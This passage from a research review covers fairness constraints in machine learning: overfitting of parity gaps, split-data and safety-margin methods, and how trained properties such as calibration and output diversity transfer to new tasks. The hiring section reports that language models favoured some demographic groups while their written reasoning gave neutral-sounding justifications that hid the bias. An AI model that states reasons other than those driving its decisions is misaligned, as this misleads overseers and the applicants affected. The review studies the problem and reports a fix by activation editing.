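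One response is to train less of the network under the fairness constraint. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training the network normally, then fine-tuning only its last layer under the constraint.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Fairness still overfits in more recent experiments, especially when data is scarce. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS with and without penalties for unequal predictions. With every method, predictions were more unequal on test data than on training data. Some penalties slightly reduced this difference, but others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

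Their theory relates the expected difference between the test gap and the training gap to how much the trained model depends on the particular people in its data, and to the sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$ of the two groups. Replacing one person's record can change the measured gap by at most about

$$\frac{1}{n_A+2}+\frac{1}{n_B+2} .$$

This is 0.004 with 500 people in each group, but 0.011, nearly three times as large, with 900 in one and 100 in the other. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) also finds that a measured parity gap carries over to fresh data only if the model depends little enough on its sample and neither group is a vanishing share of the population. A model that carries little information about group membership can still overfit people's other features, so limiting that information alone isn't enough.

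Laakom and colleagues' practical remedy is to draw half of every training batch from each group. They report these parity gaps on COMPAS test data, with gender as the group:

| Fairness penalty | 250 records | 250, balanced batches | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

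Balancing always helped, though sometimes only slightly. The paper describes the reductions as consistently tenfold, which is close to true for the first two penalties with 2,500 records but far from true for the third. The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement, because drawing the same few people more often doesn't add people to the smaller group. Balanced batches may simply have made the penalty work better in training.

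Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of the reduction in unfairness achieved in training can persist on test data. They trained a small network to predict high income from 14,333 census records from Oklahoma, and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. With one of the two methods they judged the best compromise, a measure of unequal positive predictions (lower is better) was 0.074 in training and 0.083 on test data, compared with 0.095 and 0.098 for an unconstrained network. The constraint raised the test error from 20.9% to 22.3%.

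A second experiment used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. A network with a fixed penalty met all five limits in training but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on test data. The networks were small and trained on tables of census data, so the results don't overturn Cherepanova and colleagues' findings on large image networks.

Thresholds adjusted after training can also overfit. With the tiny groups left out, there was only one large gap that Narla's thresholds did not narrow, and it narrowed when Narla chose the thresholds on held-out data.

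### Choosing the multipliers on separate data

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) give the two players in the Lagrangian game different data. The program splits the records in half, adjusts the model using errors and penalties on one half, and raises or lowers the multipliers using the actual rates measured on the other. If the model looks fair only on the half it learned from, the rates on the other half still show a gap, so the multiplier keeps rising.

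This reduces overfitting because the second half of the data influences the model only through the multipliers. A network may have millions of adjustable numbers, but there is only one multiplier per constraint. The researchers' bound on the difference between the validation rates and the true rates therefore depends on the number of constraints, not the size of the model. With 10,000 validation cases, losses that range from 0 to 1 and a training tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 percentage points for one constraint and 7.6 for sixteen, at 95% confidence.

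They compared this method with using all the data for both purposes. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 runs, and a negative breach means that every constraint was met by some margin.

| Task | Breach on test data, shared data | Breach on test data, split data | Test error, shared data | Test error, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 2.2 points | −0.8 points | 17.3% | 19.9% |
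| Business records | 7.3 points | 7.2 points | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Splitting the data reduced the breach on three tasks but increased the error rate, because the model had half as many examples to learn from. It didn't help with the business records, where splitting the small countries' data left even less for each purpose.

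The guarantee assumes that the validation data is an independent sample from the same population, and that some model satisfies every constraint by a margin. It also requires a training step that finds nearly the best model for any given multipliers, or loss functions with a single well-defined minimum. The experiments used simpler algorithms that don't meet these conditions.

The method differs from Cherepanova and colleagues' use of held-out images, in which the whole network learned from the held-out penalty. It probably wouldn't have fixed their X-ray network either, because raising the weight on a training gap that is already close to zero changes little.

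### Adding a safety margin

A developer can also aim for a stricter limit in training. If $\hat g$ is the measured gap, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is its typical chance error and $\varepsilon$ is the real limit, the training constraint becomes

$$\hat g + z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n} \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $z$ sets the probability that the true gap is within the limit, with 0 giving 50%, 1.28 giving 90% and 1.64 giving 95%. Suppose group A's approval rate may exceed group B's by at most five points, and both rates are near one half. A 95% chance of staying within that limit requires the following training gaps.

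| People in each group | Typical chance error | Safety margin | Largest gap allowed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | 5.2 points | None |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points | 3.8 points |

With 500 people in each group, even exactly equal rates in training would not be enough. With sixteen independent constraints and 1,000 people in each group, each constraint would need a margin of about 6.1 points, which is more than the limit itself.

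Adding this margin directly makes the training problem hard to solve. Xue and colleagues instead require the limit to hold under every slight reweighting of the training data, including the one that gives most weight to the people who widen the gap. In large samples this has the same effect as adding the margin, and standard training methods can handle it.

They tested it on the Adult data with logistic regression, running 100 trials for each limit on the gap between men and women, from one to five points. Ordinary constrained training broke the limit about half the time. With the margin, the limit held about as often as the researchers had specified, whether they chose 60%, 75%, 90% or 95%. The 95% setting raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

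The proof assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the population on which the developer will use the model. It also assumes smooth loss functions, a single best solution, and a constraint that actually restricts that solution. The stated probability is exact only as the sample grows very large. Logistic regression fits these conditions reasonably well. A large neural network doesn't, since many settings of its parameters fit the training data equally well.

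### A test that can reject every model

*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Philip Thomas and colleagues, 2019) makes no assumptions about the kind of model. Its program sets aside part of the data for a safety test and uses the rest to find a candidate model that is accurate and looks likely to pass. It then uses the safety data to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's gap. If the bound is within the limit, the program returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

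Suppose the safety data contains 1,000 people from each group and the limit is again five points in one direction. At 95% confidence, the candidate passes only if its measured gap is at most 1.3 points. This controls the risk of releasing an unfair model, since a model whose true gap is exactly five points passes 5% of the time. But the program also rejects many fair models. A model with a true gap of two points passes only 38% of the time, and one with no gap passes 72% of the time.

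These figures assume that the chance errors follow a bell curve, which is approximately true for large groups. A developer who doesn't want to rely on this can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded measurements and any sample size. The margin then grows from 3.7 to 5.5 points, so no model with a measured gap of zero or more could pass. Even a model with a measured gap of zero would pass only if each group had about 1,200 people.

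The guarantee requires that the safety data play no part in choosing the candidate. A developer who gets "No Solution Found", changes the model and tests it again on the same data starts to fit the model to that data. Using fresh safety data for each attempt avoids this problem, but the chance of at least one false pass still grows with the number of attempts. If ten models in a row have true gaps exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

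### The theory of constrained learning

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, prove that any family of models learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable under constraints. A family is learnable in the ordinary sense if, given enough data, a training method can find a model in it whose true error is close to the best possible, with high probability. Learnability under constraints also requires the chosen model to come close to meeting every constraint in the population.

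Under this result, a model could still break the limit half the time. The result guarantees only that any breach will be small, within a tolerance that shrinks as the amount of data grows. If the tolerance is one point, a lender with a limit of five points could train for a limit of four to stay within the legal limit.

Solving the constrained problem directly is often impractical for neural networks, so Chamon and Ribeiro also analyse training with Lagrange multipliers. Their guarantee for this method requires a family of models rich enough to come close to the ideal solution, and at least one model that meets every constraint with room to spare. It also requires enough data for training averages to be close to true averages for every model in the family. The X-ray network violated this last condition, since its gap was near zero on the training data but not on the test data. Barthakur and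 Chamon's later work on exact equality belongs to the same line of theory.

Proofs about generalisation also don't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the solution. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the available algorithms in 2025 and found none with a convergence proof that covers neural networks trained under constraints estimated from samples.

### When fresh data is cheap

A developer who wants a language model to meet a target share has an advantage over a lender, because the model can produce as many new outputs as needed. In Smith and colleagues' experiment with stories about workers, the model wrote new stories for every training step, 12,800 per profession in total, so it had no fixed set to memorise. After training, another 10,000 stories about lawyers would be enough to measure the share of women to within about one percentage point. But Smith and colleagues trained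 on only eight professions, and a developer could learn little about a ninth from more stories about those eight.

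## Does the property carry over to new prompts, tasks and populations?

A trained property transfers if it also appears on prompts, tasks or populations that were left out of training. Transfer is likely to be difficult because the right correction depends on where the model starts. The odds multiplier that moves a profession from 18% women to 50% would move one at 5% to only 19%, and one at 60% to 87%.

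A model might instead learn a more general habit, such as treating each gender as equally likely for a character, varying its answers or admitting doubt. Such a habit would work from any starting point. If the training prompts all start from the same share, the fixed factor and the general habit produce identical outputs on them, so only a test on other prompts can distinguish the two.

### Six professions left out of training

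Smith and colleagues ran such a test on their story-writing model. They trained it on eight professions, then asked it for stories about six others, with the same prompt and the same target of equal numbers of men and women. They measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their total, so 0 means an even split and 1 means every character has the same gender.

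The imbalance fell significantly for four of the six professions and rose for the other two. The results average five training runs, each with 2,048 stories per profession, so chance variation between stories explains little of these changes. But six professions is a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all professions, four successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

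Overshooting could explain the two failures. If a profession went from 60% women to 87%, its imbalance would rise from 0.20 to 0.74. This is only a guess, because the measure ignores direction, and a profession that became even more male could show the same rise. Recording the share of women in each profession would show which of the two happened.

### Learning to vary answers

The best early evidence for a general habit comes from *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), which asked three chat models for a random number between 1 and 10. Gemma and Llama-2 each put more than 60% of their probability on five, and Mistral put more than 25% on eight. No model produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts. When asked for a random English first name, Gemma answered "Anya" about 40% of the time.

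The researchers then trained the models to match a target distribution $p^*$ by minimising

$$-\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution. This is the logarithmic score averaged over the target, so it is lowest when the two distributions match. For the numbers, the target gave each of the ten a probability of one tenth. Nobody can list every first name, so for names the researchers used a sample of 200 drawn from American birth records.

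Training took at most 50 steps and changed less than 0.1% of each model's parameters. Before training, Llama-2's answers had the entropy of an even spread over about three numbers, and afterwards they were almost perfectly even over ten numbers. The same model gave 129 different first names in 1,000 attempts before training and 490 after, and most of the names it produced were not among the 200 in its training sample.

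Some of this carried over to new requests. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama-2 also picked numbers nearly evenly from ranges such as 1 to 45, and when the instructions were worded differently. A harder test used six tasks: first names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations. The researchers trained on five and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each task. Entropy rose substantially on the omitted task for all three models. For countries and fruits, however, it stayed well below the level the models reached when training included those tasks.

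The researchers also tested whether the property would carry over to a longer piece of writing. They asked Llama-2 for 1,000 biographies of invented people, before and after training on the six short tasks. They trained a third version of the model on 210 sets of biographical details that a program had generated with roughly balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces. The table gives the most common value of each detail and how often it appeared.

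| Detail | Original model | Trained on the six short tasks | Trained on balanced details |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Evelyn, 284 | Luna, 32 | Hava, 14 |
| Birth year | 1985, 764 | 1985, 211 | 1921, 39 |
| Birthplace | Paris, 305 | Mumbai, 35 | Choloma, 16 |
| Gender | Female, 966 | Female, 762 | Female, 487 |

Training on short tasks made the names and places far more varied, but three quarters of the people were still women and a fifth were still born in 1985. The model had learned to vary its answers but not to match any particular proportion. It produced equal numbers of men and women only when the training data contained equal numbers.

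These experiments also don't show what general habit the model learned. All the training and test targets were broad, so a model could succeed by flattening whatever distribution it started with. To match a lopsided target, such as a 70/30 split, it would have to use the prompt.

### Matching a distribution that the prompt describes

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on many different target distributions. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems in a set format and draws from random number generators. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, then gives many outputs from the same source in random order. The loss is the logarithmic score on those outputs alone. A model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description to predict the first output well, and then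 adjust to the examples it has seen to predict the later ones.

They kept some data sources entirely for testing. On seven unfamiliar datasets, they gave each model only a description and a question, then compared its probabilities with the true distribution. They tested three families of models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which gave 21 comparisons between the trained version and the original pretrained model. The trained version was closer to the true distribution in ten, about equally close in ten and further away in one.

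The average distance, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.069 after the new training. This measure is a symmetrical relative of KL divergence and is zero when two distributions match. The developers' own assistant versions of the same models were much further off, at 0.228. When Sorensen and colleagues applied the new training to these assistant versions, the average also fell to 0.069. The training's success therefore doesn't depend mainly on starting from pretrained models, and it can restore the closer match that was lost in assistant training.

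The trained models also gave more varied answers on 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. From a description alone, they gave 36.7 different valid answers per 100 attempts. The assistants gave 11.7, because they repeated themselves, and the pretrained models gave 5.8, because they often misunderstood the task. Results on open-ended chat requests were less consistent. On one set of 100 prompts, the trained Gemma model gave more distinct usable answers than either the assistant or the pretrained model. On another set, it did no better than the pretrained model and often ignored requirements such as "in five words". The trained models were still worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability.

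### Predicting how people will answer

Opinion surveys are a demanding test because each question has its own distribution of answers, which the prompt doesn't state. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments to predict a person's response from demographic details, the question and the version of the experiment the person saw. They tested the models on the other 40.

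The measure was how far responses would have to move on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Before training, the two open models were no closer to people's answers than a uniform guess.

| | Distance from human responses in unseen experiments |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 |
| Llama 3 8B, before and after training | 0.219, 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before and after training | 0.205, 0.151 |
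| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, five examples in the prompt | 0.161 |
| Random resampling of the human responses | 0.125 |

Training reduced the distance by 30% for Llama and 26% for Qwen. Qwen achieved part of that improvement without training, reaching 0.166 when it was just asked to reason first. Qwen's predictions for individual people also became less accurate, falling from 72.9% to 69.5% on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. As with the 70/30 split, a model that reproduces the full range of answers predicts individual answers less accurately.

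Transfer was stronger when the test differed less from the training data. When the researchers trained on some versions of an experiment and withheld others, the distance for Llama fell by 71%. When they withheld some questions instead, it fell by 49%. They suggest that a model can learn how people usually answer a question and then needs to predict only the effect of a new version. If that effect is small, repeating the usual answers would work well, so the 71% is weaker evidence than the 30% that the model can predict new experiments.

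Kolluri and colleagues also report a 10.6% reduction in demographic parity difference. They use the term for the gap in how well the model predicts the best-predicted and worst-predicted demographic groups, not for a gap in acceptance rates. Average error across demographic categories fell by 28.5%, so the gap grew by about a quarter relative to the remaining error. All the participants were American, so the study provides no evidence about transfer to other countries.

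### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model's accuracy varies from task to task, so its confidence should too, and a general habit of sounding less certain is not enough to keep it calibrated. Suppose a model always states 62% confidence. On questions it gets right 62% of the time, its calibration error is zero. On an easier set where it is right 90% of the time, the error is 0.28, and on a hard set where it is right 10% of the time, the error is 0.52.

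Damani and colleagues trained models with RLCR, which adds the Brier penalty to the reward for correctness, then tested them on kinds of questions not used in training. They tested the HotpotQA model on six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics, and the mathematics model on five. The table gives expected calibration error for the kinds of questions used in training and for the new ones.

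| Method | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Mathematics | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar questions in both experiments, while rewarding correctness alone made calibration on them worse than before training. But the HotpotQA model trained with RLCR still had an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, seven times its error on familiar ones. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often still high in absolute terms. When the model gave several conflicting answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

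The HotpotQA model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the other datasets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its overall level of confidence carried over less well. The mathematics model's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. A developer could correct the overall level with a few hundred labelled answers from a new task, but improving how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones would be harder.

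Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than a separate confidence model: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the same internal information to answer and to judge the answer. They tested only the first. The reward mattered more than the written analysis, as it did on HotpotQA. Without the analysis, the error of the model trained on HotpotQA rose from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar datasets, still far below the 0.46 of the model trained for correctness alone.

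The warm-up on 500 worked examples further reduced the mathematics model's error on unfamiliar datasets to 0.18. Its accuracy on those datasets dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have since trained models with RLCR's reward, with mixed success. Tan and colleagues found that a small Qwen model trained with the reward on mathematics was well calibrated on test problems from the same collection. But *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions stayed overconfident even on the training task. Over 437 training steps, its average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The training settings had received little tuning, so this result shows only that the reward doesn't guarantee calibration.

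Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, retrained RLCR and compared it with their own reward, CARE, on unfamiliar tasks. They measured coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of a model's answers that can be accepted, starting from the most confident, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. This is stricter than calibration. A model that never states more than 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time when it states 90%, may be perfectly calibrated and still have zero coverage.

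CARE is a set-level reward. The program pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the threshold that would keep errors within a chosen tolerance. A right answer gets a positive reward if its confidence is above the threshold and a negative one if it is below, and the reverse holds for a wrong answer. Further rewards encourage the model to use many confidence values, because otherwise it tends to use only a few round numbers.

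| Training and test | RLCR, coverage at 5% risk | CARE, coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on other tasks | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on other tasks | 12.3% | 23.6% |

CARE still had an advantage on other tasks, but it shrank from about 42 points on mathematics to 11. On a measure that summarizes errors at every level of coverage (lower is better), the two mathematics models scored almost the same on unfamiliar tasks, with 38.7 for RLCR and 37.7 for CARE, compared with 50.1 for training on correctness alone. This supports Damani and colleagues' finding that RLCR's confidence remains informative outside its training task.

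Coverage is limited as evidence of transfer because Rodriguez and Rohrbach choose the threshold after seeing which test answers are right. A user with a new kind of question doesn't have those labels. If 85% confidence marks the safe answers in mathematics but 95% does in medicine, someone who uses the mathematics threshold for medicine can accept unsafe answers, even if the model has good coverage on both.

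How much the new task differs from the training task probably matters too. *CalibraRL* (2026), which rewards appropriate confidence and abstention, reports positive scores when models trained on either of two question-answering datasets were tested on other datasets. Those were also question-answering tasks, so the change was smaller than going from mathematics to trivia.

### Equal treatment in a different population

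A fairness correction can overshoot in a new population, just as a correction to a share of stories can. The lender in the loan example approved half of each group by using thresholds of 55% for group A and 45% for group B. Suppose it opens a branch in another city, where chances of repaying are spread evenly from 30% to 80% in both groups. With the old thresholds, it would approve 50% of group A and 70% of group B. This gap is as large as the one the thresholds originally removed, but it favors group B instead of group A.

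Other changes do less harm to parity. If the new city has more applicants from group B, but each group's chances of repaying are distributed as before, each group's approval rate stays the same. If people with the same records become less likely to repay, the lender's decisions don't change, so parity holds but more borrowers default.

Hospitals encounter several such changes at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied two medical applications in which fairness failed to carry over, and found that the real changes were more complex than researchers often assume. They argue that the success of any remedy depends strongly on the structure of the change, which they identify with tests of conditional independence. Such a test might check whether the model's inputs still differ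 between two hospitals for patients with the same diagnosis and age. If they do, the hospitals differ in more than their mix of diagnoses and ages.

### Hiring tests with realistic detail

A change in the prompt can also bring back unequal treatment. Researchers had found that simple instructions against bias removed most differences by race and gender when language models screened job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with more realistic prompts. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

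Karvonen and Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded, and found little bias with short prompts. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. In every model and setting where differences appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

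This result shows that a developer can't rely on a test with short prompts. Trained fairness might not fail in the same way, since the fix that failed here was an instruction. The stricter standard may have exposed an existing preference, because a model that interviews nearly everybody has little room to favour one group.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' internal calculations. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. They ran a separate set of synthetic decision prompts through each open model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ associated with race or gender. They then replaced every activation $v$ with

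$$v' = v + \big(b - \langle v,u\rangle\big)\,u ,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the component of $v$ along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups.

This change carried over from the synthetic prompts to the realistic ones. Differences in interview rates were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The change also reduced bias when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. Most models lost little general performance, although the Gemma-3 models lost between 1% and 3.7% on a general knowledge test.

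One likely reason for the success is that the formula sets the activation's component along $u$ to a fixed value, $b$, instead of adding a fixed amount, so the correction can't overshoot the way a fixed bonus can. However, it removes only information that lies along the chosen direction, and a developer needs access to the model's internals to use it.

### Which conditions favour transfer?

These experiments differ in how far the test was from training, how much variety the training contained and whether the target itself moved.

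| Property | Training material | What changed in the test | Did the target move? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of characters | 8 professions | The profession | No | Better for 4 of 6, worse for 2 |
| Spread of random choices | 5 tasks | The task | Little, always a broad spread | More varied on every task, least close to direct training on 2 |
| Match to a described distribution | Tasks from many sources | The task and data source | Yes | Better in 10 of 21 comparisons, worse in 1 |
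| Match to survey responses | 170 experiments | The experiment | Yes | 26–30% closer |
| Calibration | 1 subject | The subject | Yes, with accuracy | Better than the base model, but error still 0.21–0.25 |
| Equal interview rates, by internal edit | Synthetic decisions | Real résumés and job details | No | Gaps below 2.5% |

The size of the change alone doesn't explain whether the property carries over. A new profession alters one word of the prompt, yet results got worse for a third of the professions. Varied training seems to help, since the experiments with the most varied material rarely made results worse. But those experiments also used different models, losses and measures, so this comparison can't establish that the variety was the cause.

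Sorensen and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. When they trained models on 3,900 sequences from tasks that mostly have one right answer, the average distance from unfamiliar target distributions was 0.111, worse than the pretrained models' 0.083. The same number of sequences from tasks with many valid answers gave 0.086, and 38,800 such sequences gave 0.069. Both the kind and amount of data therefore matter, but the experiment doesn't separate the number of tasks from the number of examples. Kolluri and colleagues' results suggest that adding examples alone soon stops helping, because their models improved little after seeing about 10% of the participants in each experiment. The researchers did not test whether more experiments would have helped.

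Models seem to cope with a target that changes between prompts when each prompt contains enough information to work it out. A description of an urn gives the probability of each colour, and a survey question gives at least some clue to how people will answer. A question about an obscure fact doesn't indicate how likely the model is to answer correctly, so the model has to judge that from its own knowledge. This would explain why confidence transfers less completely, but nobody has tested the explanation by varying only the information in the prompt.

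Averages can also make transfer look safer than it is. If imbalance fell by 0.3 in four professions and rose by 0.2 in two others, average imbalance would still fall by 0.13. A developer who looked only at the average would release a model that had become more stereotyped about those two professions.
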